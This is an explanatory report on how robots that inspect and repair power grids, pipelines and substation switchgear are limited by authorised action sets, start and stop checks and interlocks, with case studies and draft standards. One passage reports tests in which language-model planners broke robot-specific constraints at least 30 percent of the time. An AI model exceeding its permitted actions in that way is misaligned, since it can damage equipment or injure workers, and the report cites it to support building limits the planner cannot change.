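# Limits on what robots may do when inspecting and repairing power grids, pipelines and bridges

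## What the robots do and how they are limited

Companies that run power grids, pipelines and bridges use robots to inspect and repair equipment that people can reach only slowly or at some risk. The robots include drones, four-legged walkers, crawlers that travel inside pipes, and arms that workers raise to overhead lines. Some carry only cameras and other sensors. Others tighten bolts, clamp wires onto live lines, seal joints in gas mains, or operate switches in substations, where the grid changes voltage and connects or disconnects lines. Two kinds of limit keep this work safe. Each robot may carry out only a listed set of actions, and checks must confirm that conditions are safe before and during an action.

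### Looking and touching

Robots were used for inspection first, and they already do it at scale. Guangdong Power Grid, a provincial company in southern China, flies more than 10,000 drones on about 500,000 missions a year, according to *Guangdong power company trains robots for key tasks* (Li, 2026). In October 2026 the China Electric Power Research Institute finished a robot that looks for failed insulators, the porcelain pieces that hold a live wire away from its tower. It checks a string of 35 on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes with the power on. *China develops intelligent diagnostic robot for insulators on electricity transmission lines*, in Global Times, puts its accuracy above 95 percent. If that figure applies to single insulators, the robot could still misjudge one or two per string. An error wastes a crew's time or leaves a bad insulator in service, but the inspection does not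 damage the line.

A robot that touches equipment can damage it. It may press a sensor against concrete, apply torque to tighten a bolt, cut, drill or operate a switch. Switching takes very little force but can do great harm, because pushing the wrong button can black out a district or put voltage on a line where a crew is working. 林 (2026) writes in *电网引入具身智能，机器人上岗解放高危人力还有多远*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that a single wrong movement in live-line work (repairs on a line that stays energised) can damage equipment or injure someone. 林 expects standardised inspection to spread well before such repairs do.

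Inspection and repair can overlap. Testing for voltage is a measurement, but the robot must pick the right tester from several tools and press its tip onto a narrow contact point.

Spending is shifting towards robots that physically touch equipment. State Grid Corporation of China, which runs the grid in 26 of the mainland's 31 provincial-level regions, planned to buy about 8,500 robots in 2026 for 6.8 billion yuan. The purchase figures come from Li's *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout*, an April 2026 Jiemian News article that relies on unnamed people familiar with the plan.

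| Type of robot | Number | Budget in yuan | Average per machine | Reported work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | 5,000 | 1.5 billion | 300,000 | Inspecting substations, lines and mountain terrain |
| Humanoid | 500 | 2.5 billion | 5 million | Live-line work |
| Dual-arm | 3,000 | 1.8 billion | 600,000 | Handling equipment, responding to faults |

The remaining billion goes to research and training. By these figures, the 3,500 humanoid and dual-arm machines account for about three-quarters of the equipment budget, though Yicai lists the dual-arm type as inspection robots. Jiemian's English page converts the total to 9.4 billion dollars, which is almost ten times too high. Caixin's *Business Brief (April 27)* (2026) gives 994.7 million dollars, and Yang's *China plans to invest billions on a robot army* also gives about one billion. All of these figures come from press reports. According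 to VnEconomy's *Trung Quốc chi hàng tỷ USD xây dựng lực lượng robot*, neither State Grid nor the named suppliers had answered the South China Morning Post's request for comment.

The plan also calls for more than the robots can yet do. In November 2026 China Southern Power Grid, the country's other large grid company, held the practical round of a robot contest based on real substation jobs: inspection, an emergency switch-off, and a voltage test before a meter change. Of the 93 teams that entered, 15 reached this round. Several told 林 (2026), in *机器人走上作业一线！电力行业首个具身智能应用大赛开启实操*, that real floors and equipment positions were much harder to deal with than those in the laboratory. Many failed to open a cabinet door. Industry insiders told 林 (2026), in *机器人投入电力现场*, that the field was still in small trials and that large-scale use was some years away.

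### Who decides each movement

With some robots, a person chooses the job. In Qitaihe, a city in north-eastern China, a two-armed robot connects new lines to 10-kilovolt wires while an electrician directs it from the ground with a tablet, as the Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Китайские роботы с двумя руками работают под напряжением 10 000 В* (2026). The robot uses cameras and force sensors to refine its grip.

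Other robots follow a fixed script. Liang Shouyu, a senior engineer at China Southern Power Grid, told Yicai that programmers had hard-coded many of the movements seen in demonstrations, which makes them closer to a performance than to work. Scripted movements are predictable, but the arm will go to the same point even if someone has moved the cabinet.

The third possibility is a learned planner, a neural network that works out the steps from the task and the camera image. Some planners use a language model to turn a worker's typed instructions into robot commands. Liang wants robots that can take a job, find the route, open the cabinet, carry out the switching by the rulebook, close up and return. His reason is that once thousands of robots are at work, there will not be enough people to stand by remotely for each one.

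Planners of this kind do not reliably stay within their limits. *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a governance proposal from the start-up Wybe Labs, cites tests by Google DeepMind in which every leading model, including GPT-5, broke constraints specific to a particular robot's body at least 30 percent of the time. The tests used 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Even so, a limit is more reliable when it is built into code or hardware that the planner cannot change.

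### What a robot can do and what it may do

The robot in Qitaihe can connect wires, replace surge arresters (devices that protect a line from voltage spikes) and trim branches. A crew that sends it to trim branches doesn't need the other two functions. A saw that can reach a branch beside a live wire may well reach the wire too, so the robot's permissions should not be based on what it is able to do.

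An authorised action set lists the actions that one particular robot may carry out, with the permitted tools, places and force or speed ranges for each. Eide and Holt base their proposal on the same distinction. They attach each authorisation to one identified robot, one class of task and one site, so two identical robots can have different permissions, and one robot can have several authorisations. A site can suspend or revoke an authorisation without altering the robot. Their scheme is untested, is designed mainly for hospitals and care homes, and uses thresholds that they call unvalidated, but authorising by robot, task and site also suits a substation. It resembles the work permit that crews already use, which records a person's permission to do a named job at a named place and time.

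### The general rule

A list of allowed actions does not specify when the robot may perform them, so the robot also needs conditional checks. These test the measured state of the robot, the equipment or the surroundings to determine whether an action may start or continue. A start condition, which engineers call a permissive, must be true before an action begins. A stop condition, called a trip, ends an action already under way. A robot that touches an object also needs a force limit, the greatest force or torque it may apply to that object. This limit depends on what the object can bear, however strong the arm is.

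Write $A_r$ for the authorised action set of robot $r$, and $P_r(a)$ for the permitted tools, places and ranges of action $a$. Let $G_a$ be the start conditions of $a$ and $H_a$ its stop conditions. $\hat{x}(t)$ is the measured state at time $t$, and $V_r(a,t)$ is true while the permission is current. Robot $r$ may start action $a$ with parameters $p$ at time $t$ only if

$$a \in A_r \;\land\; p \in P_r(a) \;\land\; \big(\forall g \in G_a:\ g(\hat{x}(t))\big) \;\land\; V_r(a,t).$$

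At any later moment $t'$ it may continue only while

$$\forall h \in H_a:\ \neg h(\hat{x}(t')).$$

Every term must be true, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a failure in another. Under the first formula alone, a lapse in permission during a task has no effect, so a designer who wants to be able to withdraw permission at that stage adds the lapse to $H_a$. A lease, which is a permission for a single action that expires and can be withdrawn, works this way.

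*Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) gives household robots a rule of nearly the same form. Its "guards" are start conditions and its "abort conditions" are stop conditions. It adds invariants, which must hold in every state, so violating one is equivalent to meeting a stop condition. In its experiments, two earlier rule-based systems approved all ten simulated tasks in which the danger depended on a fact nobody had supplied, such as the contents of a bottle. This shows that a check without data has to count as failed.

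Their monitor tests conditions only before and after each action, which is too loose for repair work because a motorised driver can strip a thread partway through. The monitor needs to test the stop conditions for contact continuously while the tool is in contact.

When a check fails, the robot goes to its safe state, which may be a halt, a retreat or the completion of a step. Obi and colleagues chose a halt, after which the monitor rejects every further action, so the planner cannot resume the task. That suits a kitchen robot, but a robot with a live wire half in its clamp may do better to finish clamping it. Eide and Holt require the robot to secure whatever it holds, announce its status, withdraw, notify the responsible person and then wait.

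Two further safeguards operate outside the robot's own checks. An interlock is a mechanism or logic that blocks an operation unless other equipment is in the required state. An override lets a person stop a robot or allow it to proceed despite a failed check.

### Measured state and true state

The formulas test the estimate $\hat{x}$ because no controller has access to the true state $x$. Engineers allow for ordinary sensor error with a margin. If a gauge is never wrong by more than $e$, and the pressure must stay below $L$, requiring a reading below $L - e$ guarantees that the true pressure is below $L$. The guarantee fails if the error can exceed $e$. A gauge that sticks, or that sits on the far side of a closed valve, can read zero when the pipe is full, and that error is too large for any sensible margin to cover.

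A robot's sensor reading can be out of date by the time the robot acts on it. During this delay, called the time-of-check gap, a valve can open or a person can walk up. A second sensor helps if the first one breaks, provided the two fail separately. Two gauges on the same blocked tube will give the same wrong reading. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several safeguards that were meant to be independent.

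Many of the quantities that matter have no sensor, so the controller infers them from related measurements, as it does with bolts.

### One flange bolt

A flange is the flat ring at the end of a pipe. Bolts press two flanges against a gasket to prevent leaks. In *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025) built a robot for a similar job, an arm with a motorised socket that tightens the single bolt of a clamp around two pipe ends. The arm approaches, locates the bolt, fits the socket onto it, tightens, eases back slightly and withdraws. A person confirms each step before the next begins.

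Suppose a site authorises such a robot to tighten one bolt. The entry below is invented, except for the torque, which matches a NASA bolt test.

| Part of the entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Robot and place | Arm 2; flange 12, bolt 3 |
| Action and tool | Tighten, with the fitted socket |
| Ranges | Torque target 450 inch-pounds (51 newton-metres); contact force up to 100 newtons |
| Start conditions | Pipe section isolated, with its gauge at zero; socket fully on the bolt head |
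| Stop conditions | Contact force above 100 newtons; gauge above zero |
| Safe state | Driver off, arm still, operator informed |

On a real site, the torque would come from a written assembly procedure. *ASME PCC-1-2022*, ANSI's summary of the American standard for bolted flange joints, advises users to develop one. If a planner asks for bolt 4, or for 600 inch-pounds, the request fails before any sensor reading is considered.

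The pressure condition exists because working on the bolts of a line in service is dangerous. The trade magazine Chemical Engineering warns that replacing them one at a time can reduce the force on the gasket too much at one spot and cause a major leak. Tightening disturbs the joint less, but a bolt that snaps in the process still leaves the flange one bolt short. The gauge reading is also a stop condition because the pressure can change after the first check.

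The second start condition is easy to get wrong. Pagliara and colleagues gave their robot a bolt position that was 43 millimetres off and had the operator approve it. A check that compared the socket's position with that estimate would have passed even though the socket was off the bolt. The operator noticed the error on the camera as the arm moved in, stopped it and took over by hand. In a separate set of 20 trials with an experienced operator, such a handover took 3 to 10 seconds. The check should therefore use evidence independent of the position estimate, such as the feel of the socket engaging.

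Pagliara and colleagues drove a misaligned socket against the bolt 40 times, 20 with each of two controllers. With a rigid controller, the peak force averaged 163 newtons and the arm's own safety stop tripped in every run. With a controller that yields on contact, the peak force averaged 50 newtons and the stop never tripped. A force limit of 100 newtons would therefore not stop the yielding arm in normal work, but would stop it in a hard collision.

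Now the driver turns until the measured torque reaches 450 inch-pounds, and the action is complete. But the joint depends on the clamping force, $P$, which nobody has measured. The usual estimate is

$$P = \frac{T}{K D},$$

where $T$ is the torque, $D$ the bolt's diameter and $K$ a factor that stands mostly for friction. Tests at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center attribute most of the applied torque to friction, with only a small part stretching the bolt. So a little oil or dirt shifts $K$, and $P$ with it. In its standard for threaded fasteners NASA (2021) has engineers assume, unless tests show otherwise, that the clamping force may be 25 percent off its typical value for lubricated bolts and 35 percent off for dry ones. The same document lists 30 tests on ten sets of 3/8-inch hardware, all at 450 inch-pounds. The clamping force averaged 4,721 pounds and ranged from 3,054 to 7,760. NASA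 calls that spread unusually high, but the torque check would have passed all 30.

Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge that their robot's step can count as complete even if the joint would fail a test of something torque does not capture. They did not run the leak test that a real facility would require. On the invented site, a passed leak test should be one of the conditions for reopening the valves.

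## Robots that operate substation switchgear

Switchgear is the general name for a substation's switches and protective devices, which stand in an open yard or in rows of metal cabinets. A switch that moves at the wrong moment can do damage in a fraction of a second, whereas a badly tightened bolt may take weeks to leak. Grid companies put conditional checks on switching long before they had robots. Most of these checks are interlocks, and a robot that works on switchgear has to comply with them.

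### Switches and arcs

A circuit breaker turns current on and off. When its contacts separate, current keeps flowing briefly through an arc, a channel of gas hot enough to conduct. A chamber in the breaker confines and extinguishes the arc, so the breaker can interrupt short-circuit current as well as normal load current.

A disconnector makes a wide gap in a circuit that a breaker has already switched off, and keeps it open while people work. Unlike the breaker, it has no chamber for putting out an arc. *Advancement of Safety Features for Industrial Power System Operations and Control* (Pandya, Pandya and colleagues, 2024) describes the switchgear of a large oil and gas field, where the disconnectors cannot interrupt current. If a disconnector opens while carrying current, the arc burns in the open air and may reach the next of the three conductors that carry the supply. The resulting short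 circuit can wreck the equipment and burn anyone nearby, an event that electricians call an arc flash.

An earthing switch connects a conductor to the ground, so if someone re-energises the line by mistake, the current flows to earth and not through the crew. Closing the switch on a live conductor causes an immediate short circuit.

Many cabinets have no separate disconnector. The breaker sits on a truck and plugs into live contacts at the back of the cabinet. Turning a crank withdraws the truck until those contacts separate, which isolates the circuit. Engineers call this racking out, and the reverse racking in. Racking a breaker that is still closed has the same effect as opening a disconnector under load, and the person at the crank is standing in front of the arc.

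CIGRE's *Application of robotics in substations*, a 2020 survey by the international association of grid engineers, counted more than 1,000 patrol robots in use in outdoor substations. Robots for racking breakers or operating disconnectors were still prototypes at the time.

### The five preventions

In 1990 China's Ministry of Energy listed five mistakes that substation equipment must prevent. Chinese electricians call the list the five preventions (五防). *Application of New Five-prevention Integrated System to Substation* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2018) gives the list as follows.

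1. Opening or closing a disconnector under load, which draws an arc that nothing extinguishes.
2. Opening or closing a breaker by mistake. A wrong opening cuts off customers, and a wrong closing can put voltage on a line where people are working.
3. Switching on a circuit while an earthing switch or a portable earth (a cable that a crew clamps on by hand) still connects it to the ground.
4. Closing an earthing switch, or attaching a portable earth, on a live conductor.
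5. Entering a live bay by mistake. A bay is the space that holds the equipment of one circuit, and neighbouring bays often look identical.

Interlocks can enforce most of this list, except the second item. Adrian (2026) writes in *Five Misoperation-Prevention Logic in Substations*, an article on an electronics supplier's website, that an advisory measure is enough for breakers, while everything else needs a mandatory interlock. This is a weak source, but the rules Jiang and colleagues publish follow the same pattern.

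Some safeguards against entering the wrong bay only give warnings. *Prevention Misoperation of High Voltage Switchgear Based on Infrared Induction* analyzes deaths and injuries in high-voltage cabinets and proposes a sensor that detects a worker about to operate a cabinet and announces the bay's name and whether it is live. A robot would not respond to the sound and flashing light, so it would need the same information as data, and one condition for starting work would be that the bay is dead.

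### Taking a feeder out of service

Chinese electricians learn to isolate a feeder, a line that carries power out of a substation, as a standard exercise. The practical examination standard on the Shanghai government's website includes switching a 10-kilovolt cabinet off and on again.

Jiang and colleagues, engineers at State Grid's company in Deyang, give the rules for a typical 220-kilovolt line bay. The bay has a disconnector to each of two busbars, the heavy conductors that all the lines share. The breaker, the line disconnector and the line itself follow in that order. Two earthing switches are beside the breaker and a third is on the line side. In the example below, the line takes its power from busbar 1, and a robot has to isolate it for repair. The wrong requests are invented. The conditions come from Jiang and colleagues, except in the last row, where they give no formula and the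 rule comes from the five preventions.

| Correct action | Wrong request at that point | Condition that blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Open the breaker | Open the line disconnector straight away | The line disconnector opens only if the breaker is open |
| Open the line disconnector | Earth the line | The line-side earthing switch closes only if the line disconnector is open |
| Open the busbar 1 disconnector | Close an earthing switch beside the breaker | It closes only if both busbar disconnectors and the line disconnector are open |
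| Test the line for voltage, then earth it | Earth it while the substation at the far end still feeds it | The line-side earthing switch closes only if the line has no voltage |
| Earth both sides of the breaker, if the crew will work on it | Close the busbar 1 disconnector again | It closes only if the breaker and the earthing switches beside it are open |
| Open the gate to the bay | Open the gate next door | A gate to a live bay stays locked |

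In a cabinet with a truck-mounted breaker, racking the breaker out replaces both disconnector steps, so any request to rack it while it is closed should be blocked.

The rules of Jiang and colleagues let either disconnector move once the breaker is open, so they do not set which one opens first. Electricians customarily open the line disconnector before the busbar disconnector, in case somebody has forgotten to open the breaker. If the breaker is still closed, the arc strikes on the line side, where the feeder's own breaker can trip and clear it. An arc on the busbar side could shut down every line on that busbar. A site that wants the usual order has to add it to the robot's start conditions.

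One condition is also more complicated than the table suggests. Let $B$, $D_2$ and $C$ be true when, respectively, the breaker, the busbar 2 disconnector and the tie between the two busbars are closed. The busbar 1 disconnector may open if

$$(\neg B \land \neg D_2)\ \lor\ (D_2 \land C).$$

The left-hand half of the rule covers isolation. The right-hand half lets operators move a line from one busbar to the other without an interruption. With the tie closed, the current has a second path, so almost no voltage appears across the opening contacts. Simplifying the rule to "breaker open" would block this ordinary operation. Even the full rule leaves a gap, because the tie might open after the check and before the disconnector moves. The tie therefore has to be kept closed until the movement ends, for instance by having an operator cut the power to its controls.

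A voltage test alone cannot show that a line is safe to put back into service. Pandya and colleagues point out that a relay (the device that detects faults and trips the breaker) reads zero volts on a dead line whether or not someone has earthed it at the far end. Energising the line is safe only if it is not earthed. At the oil and gas field, the relays at the two ends exchange the positions of their earthing switches, and a line disconnector may move only if the far end is not earthed. Jiang and colleagues had built their system into 27 substations by 2018, but checks between one substation and the next were still only planned.

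### A correct sequence on the wrong feeder

Suppose a dispatcher wants feeder 7 isolated, and the robot opens the breaker of feeder 8. No interlock in the bay prevents it. For the breaker, Jiang and colleagues list the conditions for opening and for closing as "none". In the notation of the general rule, the set of start conditions $G_a$ is empty, and

$$\forall g \in \varnothing:\ g(\hat{x}(t))$$

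is true whatever the state of the substation.

If a robot sent to isolate feeder 7 opens the breaker on feeder 8 by mistake, the customers on feeder 8 lose power, but the interlocks do not stop the robot from continuing. They allow it to open feeder 8's disconnectors because the breaker is open, and then to close the earthing switches because the disconnectors are open and the line is dead. Feeder 7 is still live when the crew arrives to repair it, and the crew's remaining protection is its own voltage test and the lock on the gate.

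Engineers have good reason to let a breaker open unconditionally, because it can interrupt load safely and nothing should delay it in an emergency. Pandya and colleagues attach conditions to closing. For example, no trip signal may be present, and if both sides of the breaker are live, their voltages must be in step. But no condition on switch positions could rule out a request for the wrong feeder, since feeder 8 may be in exactly the same state as feeder 7. The request is wrong because the dispatcher intended feeder 7. The limit has to come from the authorised action set, which for this job permits only the breaker of feeder 7.

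That limit works only if the robot is at feeder 7. A camera can read the number on the cabinet, but the command may control a different cabinet. Many Chinese substations now run stored switching sequences at the press of a button, using motors in the switches. *Construction and Application of Simulation Verification Platform for One-key Sequence Control Function of Substation* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2024) treats a wrongly configured control point as a known fault in these sequences. With that fault, the screen and the work order could both show feeder 7 while the signal went to feeder 8.

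A check after each step limits the damage from an error. If the sequence opens the breaker of feeder 8 instead of feeder 7, the check shows that feeder 7's breaker is still closed, and the sequence stops. Feeder 8 has lost power by then, but the system has not earthed it, and nobody has started work on feeder 7 believing it is dead. Ding and colleagues also test the sequences in advance on a simulated copy of the substation, which finds such errors without switching anything off.

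### Where the interlock gets its data

Every condition in the table depends on a reported switch position, which can be wrong. *一起220kV变电站线路闸刀设备异常事故的分析与思考* describes a 220-kilovolt line disconnector on which a retaining clip had rusted and broken. A linkage came loose, and one of the three phases did not close when the other two did. A sensor on the drive mechanism could miss this, because the drive had moved. The same fault during opening would be more dangerous, because one conductor would stay live behind a switch that appeared to be open.

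Ding and colleagues describe two confirmations for each movement. For a breaker, the position signal has to agree with the electrical measurements. For a disconnector, the usual contact has to agree with a magnetic sensor, a microswitch or a video system. Video has the best chance of catching a broken linkage because it shows the blades themselves, while two sensors on the same drive would both miss the break. The sequence also stops if the substation reports a general fault alarm, a broken control circuit or low pressure in the insulating gas.

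In Jiang and colleagues' system, hand-operated switches and portable earths have no position sensors, so the software keeps the last position that anyone reported. An electrician carries an electronic key that records each operation, but the software updates only when the electrician returns the key to its dock after the job. Until then the software's record is out of date, so if a crew has clamped on an earth, a robot elsewhere in the substation could receive permission to energise that circuit.

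Planning software can introduce another shared error. In *Research and Application of Intelligent Anti-Misoperation Technology for Substation Switching Operation Based on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Hu, Yu and colleagues combine a map of the grid's equipment with the switching rules, use machine learning to generate a switching sequence from both, and check the sequence against the rules. They report gains in speed and accuracy on worked examples. But if the map shows a switch in the wrong place, the generator and the checker may both make the same mistake, which is a common-cause failure.

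### A robot at the control panel

The interlocks also differ in which conditions they cover, and Pandya and colleagues describe several layers. A mechanical interlock is a bar or disc that blocks one switch while another is closed. It works without power or software, but it does not respond to voltage or to anything outside the cabinet. Wiring and relays add conditions such as voltage and the state of the far end of the line. The remote-control system can repeat these conditions and add more.

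For one disconnector in the case study, only the remote-control system receives the position of the earthing switch at the far end. That system prevents an operator at a screen from closing the disconnector while the far end is earthed. The local panel has no such block, so anyone operating the disconnector there must follow the written procedure to check the far end.

A robot that turns a crank or presses a button on the cabinet is operating the switchgear locally, as a person at the panel would. The mechanical and hardwired interlocks still apply, but the robot bypasses any that exist only in the remote-control software, and it lacks an operator's knowledge of the procedure. Its start conditions must therefore include the software interlocks and the procedure's requirements, or it must get permission from the interlock system before it touches anything.

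In Jiang and colleagues' system, the control room sends a request for each remote command, a server checks it against the rules and the recorded positions, and the switch moves only after the server gives permission. The system also lets only one control point operate a device at a time. Applying this limit to robots would stop a dispatcher and a robot from operating the same switch at once.

### The draft Chinese standard

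China has no general safety standard for power robots in force. The Chinese Society for Electrical Engineering, a professional body, posted a draft in January 2026, *电力机器人安全通用要求* (general safety requirements for power robots). State Grid's research institute in Shanghai led the drafting. According to the society's drafting notes, no international, national or industry standard of this kind existed. The posted text has placeholders for its number and issue date. The society's 2026 handbook on standards schedules committee reviews of finished drafts for June and November, but no issued version had appeared by early December. International work is at an earlier stage. *Robotics for electricity generation, transmission and distribution systems* (2026), from the international electrical standards body IEC, is a survey and a roadmap.

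Annex A of the draft lists typical robots and their functions, including switching robots. A robot for switchgear cabinets racks the breaker between its working and test positions, operates the earthing switch, and plugs in or removes the control cable. It links to the five-prevention system so that its operations follow a safe order. If it meets a jam or abnormal resistance, it stops, raises an alarm and logs the failure.

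Those are the right functions, but the annex is informative, so it is not binding. The main text requires protective interlocks that stop a robot safely when danger arises, but it does not mention the five preventions. A manufacturer could apparently sell a racking robot with no link to the substation's interlocks and still meet the draft's binding clauses.

Three of those clauses bear directly on switching:

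- **Contact force.** The maker must establish how much force the object can bear and keep the robot within it. After an accidental contact the robot must make an emergency stop.
- **Least privilege.** Users and systems receive only the permissions that their task needs. An authorised action set applies the same principle to a single robot.
- **Audit logs.** The robot must record important actions and safety events with the time, the user and the result, protect the records from deletion, and keep them for at least six months.

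The force clause is written for inspection, and it requires the robot to stop once it touches the object it is inspecting. A racking tool starts its work on contact, so it needs a limit on torque throughout the travel. To verify the force clause, the draft requires testers to measure contact force on the robot, but for least privilege it requires only a review of the documents and the risk assessment. A robot could pass that review if its manual limits it to one cabinet but its software does not.

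### Spot and the 600-volt breaker

Ontario Power Generation, a Canadian electricity producer, has used Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm, to operate switchgear. A case study by Boston Dynamics, which makes Spot, describes a 600-volt breaker with a fault in its electrical protection. Ontario Power Generation judged the breaker too dangerous for a person to remove while the surrounding equipment was live. The alternative was to shut down a larger system, which staff thought would probably have meant waiting several months.

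The team practised on a similar breaker in a training laboratory. In the first version of the procedure, an operator steered the arm to trip (open) the breaker. A person in a full protective suit then ran in, placed a socket on the racking mechanism and left, and the arm turned the socket. Boston Dynamics later automated the procedure in a laboratory test. Spot now trips the breaker, fits the socket and racks the breaker out, while a person gives high-level commands from a safe distance. Motion and Mechatronics' *Spot at Ontario Power Generation* reported this in September 2023. The Robot Report describes the utility's work as testing.

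Using Spot is clearly safer because nobody has to approach the cabinet, but it is unclear what the robot checks. Boston Dynamics describes Spot's movements but does not mention an interlock, a test that the breaker has opened, or a way to confirm that it is fully out. The abstract of the utility's own paper (Jayasinghe, Di Lisi and Zhou, in *Novel Industrial Applications of Agile Mobile Robotics*) mentions no checks either. The robot may have them, and breakers of this type usually have their own mechanical interlock that prevents racking while the contacts are closed.

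The most important check here is that the breaker is open. The contacts may not part when Spot presses the trip button, because the mechanism can stick, and this breaker was listed for removal because part of it was faulty. Racking should therefore start only after other evidence shows that the breaker is open, such as its position indicator together with a current reading of zero. The person giving high-level commands could check both on a camera, but a command such as "rack out the breaker" doesn't require that check.

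### A breaker that was not fully out

The Hunterstown power station in Pennsylvania had a simpler machine, a remote racking device that staff call a robot. The company that operates the station requires remote racking wherever an arc could deliver more than 40 calories of heat per square centimetre. About 1.2 calories per square centimetre is enough to cause a second-degree burn.

According to Combined Cycle Journal's *Hunterstown*, the old device often signalled that a breaker was fully racked out when it was only partway out and the operator was already walking towards it. A false "out" signal is worse than no signal, because it brings a person to the cabinet while the breaker may still be close to its live contacts.

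The article does not explain why the signal was wrong. A device that counts turns of the crank, or treats a stalled motor as the end of travel, would make this mistake whenever the breaker jammed. The torque check on a flange bolt has the same weakness, because both controllers measure what the robot does and infer the state of the equipment from that.

The plant bought new racking robots with a clutch that disengages before the torque can damage the breaker. This force limit is in hardware, so no software error can raise it. Staff also bought a camera that attaches by magnet, so that the operator can see the breaker's position from outside the building. The camera shows the position independently of the motor, but it helps only if the operator checks the image before going in.

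A clutch that slips or a robot that stops on abnormal resistance leaves the breaker somewhere between its two positions. The equipment is most dangerous at this point, so stopping is not the safe state that it is for many other robots. The robot has to report "stopped, position unknown", and the area has to stay closed to people until someone has established the breaker's position.

### Why people bypass interlocks

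Substations need ways to bypass their interlocks, because somebody still has to restore the supply when a sensor fails or the software has recorded the wrong switch position. Pandya and colleagues give the example of a breaker whose main relay is out of service. An operator can still open the breaker from the local panel, which does not depend on the relay. The switching procedure forbids closing it in that state, so safety at that panel depends on the operator following the procedure.

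People also bypass safeguards that get in their way. Combined Cycle Journal reports that the old racking device at Hunterstown was a "headache" and that this could have led to corners being cut, though it describes no actual case. Operators sometimes had to loosen a stuck breaker by hand before the device could move it, which brought them to the cabinet it was meant to keep them away from. With a crank already in their hands, finishing the job manually would have been quicker. The stronger robots removed both that temptation and the hazard of working at the cabinet.

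An interlock that blocks safe operations can also lead crews to bypass it. In Jiang and colleagues' system, if a crew removes a portable earth without reporting the removal, the software still records the earth as in place and prevents operators from restoring power to a line that is ready for it. After a few such false alarms, a crew may treat every blocked operation as a record-keeping error, even when the block is correct. Better position data would reduce bypassing more than a stricter rule against it.

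Delay adds to the pressure. In Ontario, the company had to choose between doing a dangerous job and waiting months for a larger shutdown. It found a robot to do the work, but a crew without one would face the same choice while carrying an unlocking key.

An operator may become impatient, and a robot arm that can turn a crank can probably also turn an unlocking key. The robot's authorised actions should therefore not include unlocking. If a person decides to override a failed check, the robot should receive a separate permission that covers only that operation and names the person.

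The logs then show how often this happens and which interlock causes it. The draft standard requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is short for that purpose, because a faulty sensor that causes one override each spring would never appear twice in the same record. Jiang and colleagues' system logs every switching operation, including abnormal ones, in a "black box" in the electronic key that holds up to 2,000 entries. Staff can read the entries but not delete them, and the entries survive for five years without power.

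## Robots that work on energised distribution lines

Interlocks in a substation make sure that equipment is de-energised before people work on it. On distribution lines, which carry power from substations to streets and buildings, crews often work with the power on so that customers keep their supply. An insulated bucket truck, whose boom does not conduct electricity, lifts electricians to the wires, though in some places it now lifts a robot instead.

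On 25 August 2025, State Grid's company in Zhenjiang, in eastern China, used a two-armed robot to replace a damaged insulator on a live 10-kilovolt line. Operators on the ground controlled it from a handheld terminal, and the job took 20 minutes, according to China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025). The company had carried out more than 50 live-line operations by the end of July, but this was its first with a robot that summer, so people were probably still doing most of the work. A robot also worked on a live 10-kilovolt line in Luoyang in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Robot takes on high-voltage maintenance in China's Luoyang* (2026). *China's State Grid has initiated the procurement and investment* (gmt8press, 2026) lists live-line work as one of the four main uses in State Grid's purchasing plan.

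### The draft rules

The news reports do not describe the checks these robots make. The most detailed published checks are for robots on lower-voltage lines. In 2025 the China Electrotechnical Society (中国电工技术学会), a professional body, drafted two standards for robots on 0.4-kilovolt lines, the last stage before the customer. These lines have three live wires, called phases, with about 400 volts between any two, and a neutral wire that is normally close to earth potential. *0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人作业规范* sets operating rules for crews, and *0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人技术规范* sets technical requirements for the machine.

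It is unclear whether the society has issued either standard. The working group finished both consultation drafts in August 2025, and the number and dates are blank in the posted texts. The society issued 40 standards that December, but the first ten entries in its list, *《团体标准评价导则》等 40项标准*, are on other subjects.

The power industry already has general operating rules for robots on distribution lines, DL/T 2318-2021. The new draft follows those rules and adds detail for 0.4 kilovolts, according to the society's explanatory note, *《0.4kV 配网带电作业机器人作业规范》编制说明*. The draft's distances therefore do not apply to the 10-kilovolt jobs in Zhenjiang and Luoyang, where the insulation and the gaps must withstand 25 times the voltage. The note also reports trials on overhead lines in which robots connected and disconnected branch wires and completed the whole procedure by themselves, but it does not give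 the number of attempts or failures.

The operating rules cover autonomous robots, which go up alone while an operator and a supervisor stay on the ground, and collaborative robots, which go up with an electrician who stands in a bucket and helps with an insulated pole. An annex sets out six jobs step by step. The drafters marked two of them, fitting a switch box and replacing an overheated clamp, as untested and still open to discussion, yet the annex is a binding part of the text. If a company used the annex as its authorised action set, the set would include these two untested procedures. Another clause guards against this by requiring a trial and the company's approval before any new kind of job.

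### Checks before the robot goes up

The crew has to measure temperature, humidity and wind before it starts. It may not work in rain, snow, hail or lightning, except on urgent repairs, which the manager in charge of production can approve once the crew has agreed on safety measures. Work is inadvisable when humidity is above 95 percent or wind is above force 5 (about 10.7 metres per second), but the crew can decide whether to go ahead.

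The temperature clause in the main text of the operating rules mistakenly advises against work between −20°C and 50°C, which covers almost all weather. The annex has the intended version, which advises against work at or beyond those limits. A crew would spot the error at once, but if a programmer copied the main-text clause into a robot's start conditions, the robot would work only in extreme cold or heat.

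Humidity can leave a damp film on insulation, which lets current creep along the surface. The operating rules allow crews to use the robot in humidity of up to 95 percent, but the technical draft only requires makers to design it for up to 80 percent. Makers must also keep the robot for 16 hours at 40°C and about 93 percent humidity, but it only has to work normally afterwards, not during the exposure.

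The crew also tests the insulating coat on the arm, the tools and the insulated equipment section by section, and replaces any part that measures below 700 megohms. At 400 volts, a part at that limit leaks about 0.6 microamperes, far too little for a person to feel, so the test can reveal damage or damp long before the leakage could hurt anyone.

Work may not start if the robot's battery is below 20 percent. The charge must also last for the whole job, which is the more useful condition because 20 percent may be enough for one wire but not for four. The tools have their own batteries. The technical draft requires the robot to run for four hours and a tool for two, so a tool could run out of charge while gripping a wire even though the robot had plenty left.

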